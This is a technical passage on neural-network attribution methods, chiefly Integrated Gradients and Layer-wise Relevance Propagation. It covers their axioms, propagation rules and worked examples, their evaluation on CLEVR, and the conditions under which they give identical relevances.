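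The paper takes this result from Friedman's work on cost sharing, a branch of economics that studies how to divide a project's cost among its participants. It then argues that the straight path is the only one that preserves symmetry. Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the score. A path preserves symmetry if it gives symmetric features equal relevance whenever they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

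Both steps were wrong as stated. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* shows that Friedman's theorem doesn't transfer to neural networks. In cost sharing, greater demand never lowers the total cost, and nobody's share is negative. But a network's score can fall as a feature increases, so an attribution method has to allow negative relevances. Allowing them also allows paths that double back, which Friedman's theorem excludes.

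Suppose the score is $x_1 x_2$ and the path goes once around the square, from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). Integrating gradients along this path satisfies all four conditions, but gives $x_1$ a relevance of −1 and $x_2$ a relevance of 2, although raising either feature never lowers the product. To exclude such cases, the paper adds a condition called non-decreasing positivity, under which no relevance may be negative if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the score. With this addition, and for suitably smooth networks, the permitted methods are exactly the averages over paths along which no feature reverses direction, and the Shapley value is one of these methods.

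Lerma and Lucas found the gap in the symmetry argument. Symmetry constrains the path only when two features have the same starting value and the same ending value, so a path can be straight in those cases and curved in all others. They constructed such a path, but called it artificial and saw no reason to use it. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) provides a practical example, proving that its own adaptive path preserves symmetry.

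Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repaired this step by adding the condition that a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not change the relevances. Units can then be chosen so that every feature starts at 0 and ends at 1. Since all features have equal values at both ends, symmetry requires them to move together, which makes the path straight. Among methods whose paths never double back, Integrated Gradients is the only one that meets both the symmetry and units conditions.

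The repaired argument is sound, but it proves less than the original seemed to. It favors a straight path over a curved one only if one accepts its conditions, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think a single best attribution method is unlikely to exist. The argument also takes the baseline as given, yet in tests on CLEVR that always used a straight path, changing only the baseline moved mass accuracy from 0.27 to 0.71.

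### Finding the words a network ignores

The best-known use of Integrated Gradients on question answering is in *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018). The paper covers three networks, which answered questions about photographs, tables and passages of text respectively. The baseline for each question was an empty question with the same photograph, table or passage.

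The network that answered questions about photographs was right 61.1% of the time. It correctly answered "very" to the question "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", but few of the question's words had high relevance. When Mudrakarta and colleagues replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical", the network still answered "very". Across the data, the words with the highest relevance were mostly general ones such as "what", "how" and "there", while informative nouns often had very little relevance.

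They then deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, and the network kept more than half of its original accuracy. But it kept 44.3% of it with no question at all, so most of the remaining accuracy came from the photographs and from what the network had learned about likely answers. In another test, they replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun such as "tweet" or "childhood", and 75.6% of the answers that had been correct did not change.

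Mudrakarta and colleagues also used the relevances to try to make the network fail. They wrote phrases that add nothing to a question but contain high-relevance words, and put them in front of the questions. For comparison, they did the same with phrases made of low-relevance words.

| Phrase added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61.1% |
| "what is the answer to" | 31.7% |
| "in not many words" | 32.5% |
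| "in not a lot of words" | 35.5% |
| Any of these three | 19% |
| "answer this for me" | 49.8% |
| "tell me" | 51.3% |
| "answer this" | 55.7% |
| Any of these three | 46.9% |

In the rows for "any of these three", an attack counts as successful if at least one of the phrases produces a wrong answer. On the table network, four phrases of this kind together cut accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, while the comparison phrases cut it only to 27.1%.

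For the passage network, the study used an existing attack that adds a misleading sentence to the passage. It checked 1,000 attempts to see whether the added sentence left out a noun or adjective that had high relevance in the question. When it did, 63% of the attacks failed, compared with 40% of the others.

The comparison phrases make this good evidence that the relevances reflected something the networks used. But it is weaker evidence for Integrated Gradients in particular, because Mudrakarta and colleagues tried no other attribution method, and Gradient × Input might have picked out the same words.

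Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Rationale Extraction for Deep QA models*, applied the method to the passage instead of the question. They used 50 steps and an all-zero baseline on four networks trained on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are phrases in a passage. They removed the passage's words in order of relevance until the answer changed, and called the removed words the network's rationale. For BERT, the rationale averaged 7% of the passage.

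On 500 questions, Ramnath and colleagues compared these rationales with words that people had marked as important. For BERT, people had also marked 94.9% of the rationale's words. When the answer's words were excluded, the figure fell to 22.8%, and the rationale contained only 5.1% of the words people had marked. They concluded that the networks' reasoning falls well short of people's. The procedure may partly explain the low overlap, because it stops as soon as the answer changes, and deleting the answer from the passage is enough to change it. Any other words that the network relied on would then never enter the rationale.

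## Layer-wise Relevance Propagation: sharing out the score layer by layer

Integrated Gradients requires the network's gradients at hundreds of altered images. LRP runs the network once on the original image, then shares out the target score backwards through the layers, using the values each neuron took during that run. According to Samek and colleagues, this takes about as much computation as one backward pass, so a graphics processor can produce hundreds of heatmaps per second.

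Bach and colleagues built the method on conservation, which means that the relevances add up to the same total at every layer:

$$f_c(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_p R_p,$$

where $j$ runs over the neurons of one layer, $i$ over those of the layer below and $p$ over the input features. Completeness only compares the two ends of this chain. Conservation is stricter, but it does not determine the shares either. They depend on the propagation rules.

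### Three propagation rules

A neuron $j$ in a linear layer computes $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$, where $x_i$ is the value of neuron $i$ below it, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them and $b_j$ is the bias. The product $x_i w_{ij}$ is neuron $i$'s contribution. The ε-rule divides relevance in proportion to these contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j.$$

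The small positive number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. It also absorbs a little relevance, mostly at neurons whose positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. With $\epsilon = 0$, the rule is called LRP-0. If $R_j$ and $z_j$ are both positive, a negative contribution gets negative relevance.

The α1β0-rule leaves negative contributions out:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(x_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_k (x_k w_{kj})^+ + b_j^+}\,R_j,$$

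where $(\cdot)^+$ turns negative numbers into zero. A neuron that held another one back gets no relevance from it, and the positive contributions share the whole amount. The name comes from a family of rules that multiply the positive shares by $\alpha$ and subtract the negative shares multiplied by $\beta$, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. The γ-rule is a compromise that keeps negative contributions but enlarges positive weights by a factor of $1 + \gamma$. As $\gamma$ grows, it approaches the α1β0-rule.

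Pixels have a rule of their own, the box-rule, which uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can take, $l$ and $h$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_k \big(x_k w_{kj} - l_k w_{kj}^+ - h_k w_{kj}^-\big)}\,R_j.$$

Here $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the positive and negative parts of a weight. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the numerator is $x_i w_{ij}$ for a positive weight and $(1 - x_i)\,|w_{ij}|$ for a negative one, so it is never negative. A bright pixel gets relevance from neurons that respond to brightness there, and a dark pixel from neurons that respond to darkness. Gradient × Input, however, always gives zero relevance to a black pixel coded as 0, as do the ε-rule and the α1β0-rule when applied to pixels.

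### A small network by hand

Suppose a small network has three inputs with values 1, 2 and 1, and two ReLU neurons, A and B. A has weights 3, 1 and −1 and no bias. B has weights −1, 1 and 2 and a bias of 1. Both neurons have the value 4. The score is 2A + B, which equals 12, and both rules give A a relevance of 8 and B a relevance of 4. The table shows the next step, with $\epsilon$ small enough to ignore.

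| | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | Relevance, ε-rule | Relevance, α1β0-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 3 | −1 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 4.8 + 0 = 4.8 |
| Input 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 3.2 + 1.6 = 4.8 |
| Input 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 + 2 = 0 | 0 + 1.6 = 1.6 |
| Bias | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 |

Under the ε-rule, input 1 gets three quarters of A's relevance because it contributed 3 of A's total of 4. The α1β0-rule counts only the positive contributions to A, which add up to 5, so input 1 gets three fifths.

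Input 3 lowers A and raises B, and the two effects on the score cancel. Setting this input to zero leaves the score at 12, so its leave-one-out score is 0. Its relevance under the ε-rule is also 0. The α1β0-rule gives it a relevance of 1.6 because the rule counts its positive contribution to B and ignores its negative contribution to A. In this network, the ε-rule relevances match the leave-one-out scores for every input, and the α1β0-rule relevances match for none.

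The ε-rule's weakness appears in deeper networks. Conservation fixes the sum of the relevances but not their size. A had a relevance of 8 and passed on 6, 4 and −2, whose absolute values add up to 12. If this happens at layer after layer, large positive and negative relevances can build up and almost cancel in the total. The α1β0-rule prevents this because it never splits a relevance into parts of opposite sign. Samek and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of gradients. They explain that LRP-0 closely follows the gradient, so in a deep network it becomes noisy as the gradients shatter.

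### Back through the Relation Network

Suppose the Relation Network answers "metal". LRP starts with that output's score and gives the other 27 outputs no relevance. It passes the score back through the three layers of the classifier to the 256 totals that the network computed by summing over pairs of cells.

A sum is a linear layer whose weights are all 1. The relevance $R_u$ of total $u$ therefore goes to the 2,401 pairs in proportion to what each pair added:

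$$R_{ij,u} = \frac{g_u(o_i, o_j, q)}{\sum_{k,l} g_u(o_k, o_l, q)}\,R_u.$$

If the total is 600 and a pair contributed 30, that pair gets 5% of the relevance. The ε-rule and the α1β0-rule give the same result at this step because the terms come from ReLUs, so they can't be negative, and the sum has no bias.

LRP then propagates relevance back through the pair MLP separately for each pair and, at the MLP's input, divides it between the pair's two cells and the question. Each cell receives relevance from the 97 pairs it belongs to, while the question receives it from all 2,401. Part of the target score therefore goes to the words, so the pixels' relevances don't have to add up to that score. With Integrated Gradients and a baseline that keeps the question, however, the pixels receive the entire difference between the input's score and the baseline's.

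In the CNN, each neuron is a linear neuron connected to a small patch of the layer below. A neuron in the first convolutional layer has 27 inputs, from 3 × 3 pixels with three colours each, and a neuron in a later layer has 216. The same rules apply, and if a value lies in several overlapping patches, its relevance is the sum of its shares from those patches. The last step, from the first layer to the pixels, uses the box-rule.

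LRP passes relevance through a ReLU unchanged. An inactive ReLU outputs zero, so it contributes nothing to the next layer and has no relevance to pass on. After training, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another. LRP can treat this as a linear layer with a single input and a bias, or one can merge it with a neighbouring layer before applying LRP. Osman, Arras and Samek (2020) tried both options in *Towards Ground Truth Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, the first version of the CLEVR-XAI comparison, and found that merging did not make the heatmaps more accurate.

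### Relevance lost to biases

In the worked example, B's bias received a relevance of 1 under the ε-rule and 0.8 under the α1β0-rule. A bias has no inputs, so its relevance never reaches the heatmap. The constants that batch normalisation adds have the same effect. Samek and colleagues therefore write conservation with an approximate equals sign.

Under the α1β0-rule, only positive biases absorb relevance, so when the target score is positive, the input relevances can sum to less than the score but not more. Under the ε-rule, a negative bias adds relevance. If a neuron's inputs contribute 6 and its bias is −2, its value is 4, and a relevance of 4 at the neuron becomes a total of 6 across its inputs.

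In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) avoided the loss in their own small networks by keeping every bias at or below zero during training. They could not do this for large image classifiers that others had already trained, so they let positive biases in those networks absorb some of the relevance. The loss does not directly lower a heatmap's relevance mass accuracy, because that measure counts only the relevance that reached the pixels. The loss matters more when someone reads a pixel's relevance as a percentage of the score.

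### Gates in the question encoder

The LSTM that encodes the question multiplies neurons together, which none of the rules above covers. At each word it updates its memory $c_t$ by

$$c_t = i_t \odot z_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1},$$

where $z_t$ is new information, and $i_t$ and $f_t$ are gates with values between 0 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ means that the LSTM multiplies the lists number by number. The input gate controls how much new information enters, and the forget gate controls how much old memory stays. An ordinary linear rule can divide relevance between the two terms of the sum, but each term is a product of a gate and a signal, and either could claim the credit.

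Suppose the gate is 0.9, the signal is 0.3 and their product has a relevance of 1.2. Samek and colleagues describe three ways to divide this relevance between the gate and the signal.

| Rule | Division | Signal | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | Everything to the signal | 1.2 | 0 |
| LRP-prop | In proportion to the two values | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| LRP-half | Equally | 0.6 | 0.6 |

All three rules are conservative. LRP-prop gives most of the relevance to the gate here, although the signal carries the information. It also breaks down when the gate and a negative signal add up to zero. LRP-all treats the gate as a weight. The gate still affects the result, since a nearly closed gate makes the product small, and a small product gets little relevance from the layer above.

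According to Samek and colleagues, earlier comparisons in simulations and on real text clearly favoured LRP-all for standard LSTMs, although other rules can do better on modified LSTMs. However, LRP-all would give no relevance to a word that affects the answer only by closing a gate on earlier words.

Samek and colleagues used several rules to make their own CLEVR heatmaps. In the LSTM, which processes the question's words, they used LRP-all for the products and the ε-rule, with $\epsilon = 0.001$, for the other layers. They used the α1β0-rule in the CNN, which processes the image's pixels, and in the Relation Network.

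### Comparing the rules on CLEVR

Osman and colleagues chose the α1β0-rule for the image through experiments. They used the same single-object questions and two accuracy measures as for the Integrated Gradients baselines. They varied the rule from layer to layer and, for each measure, used whichever method of combining the colour channels gave the best result.

| Rules | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
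|---|---|---|
| α1β0 in hidden layers, box-rule for pixels | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| α1β0 in every layer, including pixels | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| ε in the three classifier layers, α1β0 below, box-rule for pixels | Equal or slightly worse than the best | Equal or slightly worse than the best |
| ε in all fully connected layers, α1β0 in the CNN | Consistently worse | Consistently worse |
| ε in every layer | Very poor | Very poor |

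The method in the second row is the same as Excitation Backprop, another published method. The box-rule seems to help mainly by reducing the relevance assigned to the background. It raised the share of relevance on any object from 90% to 96%, and the share on the right object from 80% to 85%. With or without the rule, about 89% of the relevance that reached any object was on the right one.

The ε-rule did little harm to the results in the top three layers, more when it also covered the four layers of the pair MLP, and the most when it covered the whole network. This fits the idea that its errors build up with depth. Samek and colleagues attribute the problem to convolutional layers, where they say it is hard to tell whether a single pixel helped or hurt, and safer to credit a group of pixels together. That can't be the full explanation here, because using the ε-rule in the pair MLP lowered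 accuracy even when the CNN still used the α1β0-rule.

The ε-rule nevertheless works well on text, both in CNNs that classify documents and in recurrent networks. Osman and colleagues think the difference probably comes from the spatial structure of vision models, but they did not test this. For image classifiers, the usual advice is to combine the ε-rule in the upper layers with the α1β0-rule or γ-rule in the lower layers, because the α1β0-rule alone tends to produce heatmaps that are not selective enough. On the Relation Network, however, the α1β0-rule alone did at least as well as the combination.

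### When the best rule depends on the network

Samek and colleagues regard the choice of rules as an advantage because users who can measure the quality of their heatmaps can tune LRP to their task. For a new ReLU network, they suggest starting with the α1β0-rule, which has no parameters to tune, in every hidden layer. Osman and colleagues, however, say that an ideal method would have no free parameters. The lack of masks for ordinary photographs is as much an obstacle to tuning LRP as to choosing a baseline for Integrated Gradients.

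With a grey image as the baseline, the heatmap explains how the score differs from the score of that grey image. It is harder to say what the heatmap explains when LRP mixes the ε-rule and the α1β0-rule. A set of rules that highlights the right object on CLEVR may also fail on a network with a different layout.

Users also risk choosing the rules that give the most pleasing heatmaps. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) quotes a 2019 overview of LRP that advises users to "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". If a network relies on something odd, a faithful heatmap may be harder to understand than an unfaithful one. A theory that determined the right rule for each layer would remove this risk.

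### Deep Taylor Decomposition

Montavon and colleagues proposed such a theory in 2015. Where Gradient × Input makes one linear approximation of the whole network, Deep Taylor Decomposition makes a separate one for each neuron, whose function is much simpler. It assumes that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a constant $c_j$:

$$R_j = c_j \max\Big(0, \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big).$$

It then chooses a root point $\tilde{x}$, a set of input values at which the neuron's relevance just reaches zero. Between the root point and the actual input, the function is a straight line, so the first-order Taylor expansion is exact. Input $i$ gets

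$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = c_j\, w_{ij}\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i),$$

and these shares add up to $R_j$.

Different root points lead to different rules. Neuron A in the worked example has inputs 1, 2 and 1, weights 3, 1 and −1, and $c = 2$. Shrinking the two inputs with positive weights to a fifth of their values gives the root point (0.2, 0.4, 1), where A is zero because 0.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 0. This root point gives the same shares as the α1β0-rule, which are 2 × 3 × 0.8 = 4.8, 2 × 1 × 1.6 = 3.2 and 0. The root point (0, 0, 0) gives the same shares as the ε-rule, which are 6, 4 and −2. The box-rule comes from moving each pixel towards its lowest value if its weight is positive and towards its highest if its weight is negative.

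Montavon and colleagues chose root points that a layer could receive as input. For layers that follow a ReLU, whose outputs are never negative, the α1β0-rule uses a root point with no negative values. For pixels, the box-rule uses a root point that stays between the lowest and highest pixel values. Samek and colleagues add that a root point should be close to the actual input, and they object to LRP-0 because its root point, the origin, is usually far away. They also extend the approach to LSTMs, where a root point that sets the signal to zero and leaves the gate unchanged leads to LRP-all.

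For networks with one hidden layer, no positive biases and no negative inputs, Montavon and colleagues proved that the α1β0-rule conserves relevance and never makes it negative. For deeper networks, they also had to assume that $c_j$ stays constant as the neuron's inputs move to the root point. They argued that $c_j$ depends only weakly on those inputs because it is an average over many neurons in the layers above.

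They tested the theory on pictures of two handwritten digits side by side, training a network to output 100 if one of them was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. Even with a second hidden layer, the pixels' relevances added up to the score. This confirms conservation, which the rules guarantee in a network with no positive biases, but it doesn't show that each pixel received the right share. They judged the heatmaps by eye for two large photograph classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet.

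The theory supports the arrangement that did best on CLEVR, which uses the α1β0-rule in the hidden layers and the box-rule for the pixels. But the Relation Network does not meet the theory's conditions. Osman and colleagues trained it in the ordinary way, so its biases can be positive and its scores negative. The network also applies batch normalisation after each ReLU in the CNN, so the next layer can receive negative values. Osman and colleagues suggested training a version that meets the conditions on biases and scores, to see whether its heatmaps are more accurate.

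### Sixt and Landgraf's objections

Sixt and Landgraf argue that the theory justifies too much. Their first objection is about where the root points lie. A ReLU network is made of linear regions, and its gradient is constant within each one, so a first-order Taylor expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. They proved that going layer by layer does not enlarge this region, and the LRP rules do not guarantee that the root points stay inside it.

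To check, they built a random network with three layers of ten neurons and no positive biases, and computed the root points for 1,000 random inputs. For every rule they tried, some root points had a different gradient from the input and so lay in another region. At some root points, the network's output was exactly the same as at the original input, so the difference between the two points can't explain the output.

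The second objection is a dilemma about the root points. If they stay fixed while the input changes slightly, the whole procedure reduces to the network's gradient, which the theory was meant to avoid, times the distance from the root point. This is close to Gradient × Input. If the root points move with the input, as they do for the α1β0-rule, the result also depends on how they move. The theory hardly restricts this, so a user could choose root points to justify any heatmap.

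Much depends on whether $c_j$ stays constant. It does in the worked example, because only a weighted sum lies above A. In a deep network, moving to a root point can switch ReLUs in higher layers on or off, which changes $c_j$. Samek and colleagues argue that the change is small, because many neurons contribute to the sums that determine $c_j$. Sixt and Landgraf's experiment on a small untrained network shows that the expansion is often not exact. However, they counted any difference in gradient as a failure and did not measure how much the relevances would change. Samek and colleagues do not put a limit on the error either.

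The dilemma is a more serious problem for the theory than the experiment, because even if every approximation were accurate, the theory would allow many sets of root points and give only loose reasons for preferring one. LRP's rules still conserve relevance, apart from the effects of biases and $\epsilon$, because conservation follows from their formulas. But Deep Taylor Decomposition can't prove that the α1β0-rule divides relevance correctly, so the case for the rule depends on experiments such as CLEVR-XAI.

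Sixt and Landgraf also tested the rule on CLEVR. They trained their own Relation Network, which reached 93.47% accuracy and had an 8 × 8 grid instead of 7 × 7. For 1,000 questions, they compared the α1β0 heatmap for the correct answer with one for a wrong answer of the same kind and one for a different question about the same image. Changing the question moved the relevance to other objects, but switching to the wrong answer did not visibly change the heatmap.

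Their explanation is that the question enters the network beside the cells, at the bottom of the pair MLP, and changes the activations that the rule uses to divide relevance. The choice of answer enters only at the top, and the α1β0-rule loses most of the information from the upper layers on the way down. A heatmap could therefore highlight the right object without containing any evidence for "metal" over "rubber".

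The test is less severe than it appears, because the evidence for either answer to a question about a sphere's material lies on the sphere, so both heatmaps should mark it. The heatmaps should still differ, since a shiny highlight supports "metal" and counts against "rubber", but a rule that leaves out negative contributions has trouble showing this. Scoring heatmaps against masks of whole objects won't reveal the problem, because a heatmap for the wrong answer would score just as well.

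The combination of rules that Osman and colleagues found nearly as accurate, which uses the ε-rule in the classifier, may help. On image classifiers, a similar combination produces heatmaps that do change with the class. Sixt and Landgraf accept this but note that the α1β0-rule still fixes the pattern within each patch of the image, so the upper layers can only make whole patches stronger or weaker. They did not try the combination on CLEVR.

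## When the three methods give the same numbers

Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and LRP produce identical heatmaps when the network consists only of weighted sums and ReLUs without biases, Integrated Gradients uses a baseline of zero, and LRP uses the ε-rule in every layer with $\epsilon$ close to 0. If two of the methods produce different heatmaps for the same answer, at least one of these conditions doesn't hold.

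### Scaling the input

Suppose every pixel value in an image doubles. In a network of this kind, every neuron's value doubles too. A weighted sum without a bias doubles when its inputs double, and a ReLU passes on the doubled value if it is positive and still outputs zero if it is negative. Max pooling and average pooling behave the same way. For any positive number $\alpha$, therefore,

$$f_c(\alpha x) = \alpha f_c(x).$$

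Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ gives

$$\alpha\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

The factor $\alpha$ cancels, so the gradient is the same at every point on the straight path from zero to the input. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along that path, and this average equals the gradient at the input. Its relevances are therefore $x_i \cdot \partial f_c/\partial x_i$, the same as those of Gradient × Input.

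Differentiating with respect to $\alpha$ instead, and setting $\alpha = 1$, gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}(x) = f_c(x).$$

Gradient × Input is therefore complete in these networks, although it isn't in general.

### Why the ε-rule follows the gradient

Shrikumar and colleagues proved the link to LRP in 2016, working backwards from the output. They showed that, with $\epsilon = 0$, each neuron's relevance is its value times the gradient of the target score with respect to it. This is true of the output neuron, whose relevance is the score and whose gradient is 1. Suppose it is also true of the neurons $j$ in some layer, so that $R_j = z_j\,g_j$, where $g_j$ is the gradient with respect to the weighted sum $z_j$. For the layer below, the ε-rule gives

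$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,z_j\,g_j = x_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,g_j = x_i\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

The sum $z_j$ cancels, and the last step is the chain rule. The argument still holds with ReLUs, because an active ReLU has a slope of 1 and passes relevance through unchanged, while an inactive one has a slope of 0 and no relevance to pass on.

This proof also holds for ReLU networks with biases, provided that $z_j$ in the denominator includes the bias, as it does in the ε-rule. Gradient × Input and the ε-rule therefore agree with or without biases, and only their agreement with Integrated Gradients requires the scaling property.

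In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona and colleagues extended the result to other nonlinearities. They showed that the ε-rule is equivalent to Gradient × Input with a modified gradient, in which the slope of each nonlinearity $\sigma$ is replaced by the ratio of its output to its input, $\sigma(z)/z$. For a ReLU, this ratio equals the slope, since both are 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not. For tanh, which LSTMs use, the ratio and the slope can differ widely. For example, if a tanh neuron has a single input of 2, a weight of 1 and no bias, then $z = 2$, the output is 0.96 and the slope is 0.07. Gradient × Input therefore gives the input a relevance of 0.14, while the ε-rule gives it 0.96.

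Integrated Gradients also gives 0.96 here, because the ratio is the average slope between 0 and $z$ when the function passes through the origin. In a deeper network, the ε-rule and Integrated Gradients can still differ, because the ε-rule averages each neuron's slope separately, while Integrated Gradients averages the gradient of the whole network as all the neurons change together.

### Networks trained without biases

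In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) used the scaling property as a rule for designing networks. They wanted to correct a network during training whenever its relevances fell on unwanted features, so they needed to compute new relevances at every training step. Integrated Gradients is slow for this, but in a network without biases, Gradient × Input gives the same result with a single gradient. They trained three image classifiers with and without biases and measured the average relative difference between the two methods. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five highest scores.

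| Network | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Top-5 accuracy, without | Difference between methods, with biases | Difference between methods, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small remaining differences come from approximating the integral with a finite number of steps. In networks with biases, the two methods gave very different heatmaps, so their agreement in theory does not mean they will agree on ordinary networks.

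Hesse and colleagues also reduced the contrast of the test images by multiplying every pixel by a factor below 1. The accuracy of the ordinary AlexNet fell sharply, while that of the version without biases did not change. In a network without biases, scaling the image scales all the class scores by the same factor, so their order stays the same.

Besides slightly reducing accuracy, removing biases forces the network to give an all-zero input a score of zero, which may not suit the task. The shortcut also fixes the baseline at zero. On CLEVR, black was the worst of the three baselines for Integrated Gradients, so the three methods could produce identical heatmaps that all depend on a poor baseline.

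### One neuron, four sets of relevances

A single ReLU neuron is enough to show how the agreement breaks. Let

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$$

with inputs $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, so that $h = 4 - 1 = 3$. Then add a bias of −1, which lowers the output to 2. The table gives the relevances of $x_1$ and $x_2$, with a zero baseline for Integrated Gradients.

| Method | No bias, output 3 | Bias of −1, output 2 |
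|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | (4, −1) | (4, −1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (4, −1) | (2.67, −0.67) |
| LRP, ε-rule | (4, −1) | (4, −1), with −1 left on the bias |
| LRP, α1β0-rule | (3, 0) | (2, 0) |

The α1β0-rule differs even without a bias. It ignores the negative contribution of $x_2$ and gives the whole output to $x_1$.

Changing the baseline also ends the agreement between the methods, even when the network has no bias terms. If Integrated Gradients starts from (1, 1), where the output is 1, only $x_1$ changes along the path. The relevances become (2, 0), which add up to the output's rise from 1 to 3.

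With the bias, the weighted sum at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from zero to the input is $3\alpha - 1$. It is negative for the first third of the path, so the ReLU is off and the gradient is zero there. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over the whole path, which gives two thirds of the original gradient, so its relevances add up to 2. Gradient × Input uses only the gradient at the input, where the ReLU is on, so its relevances add up to 3.

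With a bias of +1 instead, the output would be 4 and the ReLU would be on along the whole path, so Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and the ε-rule would all still give (4, −1). In ReLU networks, biases make Integrated Gradients differ from Gradient × Input only when they cause some ReLU to switch on or off between the baseline and the input.

The relevance that the ε-rule leaves on the biases has an exact formula. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that the output of a ReLU network is

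$$f_c(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial b_k},$$

where $k$ runs over all the biases in the network. For the neuron with a bias of −1, the first sum is 3 and the second is −1. They argue that relevance for the biases should be part of the explanation, since it accounts for the full output without a baseline.

Their formula also gives another view of saturation. The earlier example $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ has two biases, both equal to 1. At $x = 2$, the ReLU is off, so the formula assigns the entire output of 1 to the outer bias and nothing to $x$. Integrated Gradients from zero assigns all of it to $x$. Both attributions sum to the output, but the formula describes how the network computes its output at $x = 2$, while Integrated Gradients describes how the output changes from $x = 0$ to $x = 2$.

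The methods can agree and still be wrong. When the neuron has no bias, the three methods give $x_1$ a relevance of 4. But setting $x_1$ to zero makes the weighted sum −1, which turns the ReLU off, so the output falls by only 3. The three methods assume that the neuron behaves linearly, so their agreement is no more reliable than that assumption.

### Multiplication

Multiplying inputs makes the methods disagree, even with no bias and the same baseline. One example is the earlier product $x_1 x_2$, which equals 6 at (2, 3).

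| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| LRP, equal split | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| LRP, $x_1$ as a fixed gate | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Gradient × Input doubles the output because doubling both inputs multiplies a product by four. Hesse and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If $f_c(\alpha x) = \alpha^k f_c(x)$ for some $k \geq 1$, the gradient at the point $\alpha x$ is $\alpha^{k-1}$ times the gradient at $x$. Integrating $\alpha^{k-1}$ from 0 to 1 gives $1/k$, so

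$$R_i^{\mathrm{IG}} = \frac{1}{k}\,x_i\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

A ReLU network without biases is homogeneous of degree $k = 1$, and a product of two inputs has degree $k = 2$. Dividing Gradient × Input by two makes it match Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline for the product, but not for a function such as $x_1 x_2 + x_1$, whose terms have different degrees.

The equal split also matches Integrated Gradients for other baselines if it applies only to the joint part of the change. Suppose the baseline is (1, 1), so the product rises by 5. Raising $x_1$ alone by 1 would add 1, and raising $x_2$ alone by 2 would add 2. The remaining 2 is the joint part, which arises only because both inputs rise. Shrikumar and colleagues divided this part equally in DeepLIFT, which gives relevances of 2 and 3, the same as Integrated Gradients. The match can fail for a product of three factors.

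The LRP-all rule for LSTMs treats $x_1$ as a fixed gate. The product is then linear in $x_2$ with slope 2, so $x_2$ gets 2 × 3 = 6. This is Gradient × Input with the gate held constant, a technique that Arras, Puri and colleagues also use to compute LRP in transformers.

The doubling has affected at least one published comparison. When Ancona and colleagues tested LRP on an LSTM, they used the ordinary gradient to propagate relevance through the products, which gives each factor the product's full relevance. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, objected that this violates conservation, LRP's central property, and that the LRP results were therefore inconclusive. The objection is fair, because the test measured a hybrid method, part LRP and part gradient, which LRP's developers had not proposed.

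### What separates the heatmaps on the Relation Network

The Relation Network contains only weighted sums, ReLUs and batch normalisation between the pixels and the answer, and the proof by Shrikumar and colleagues covers all of these. If every layer uses the ε-rule, LRP should therefore give the same pixel relevances as Gradient × Input, apart from the small effect of $\epsilon$.

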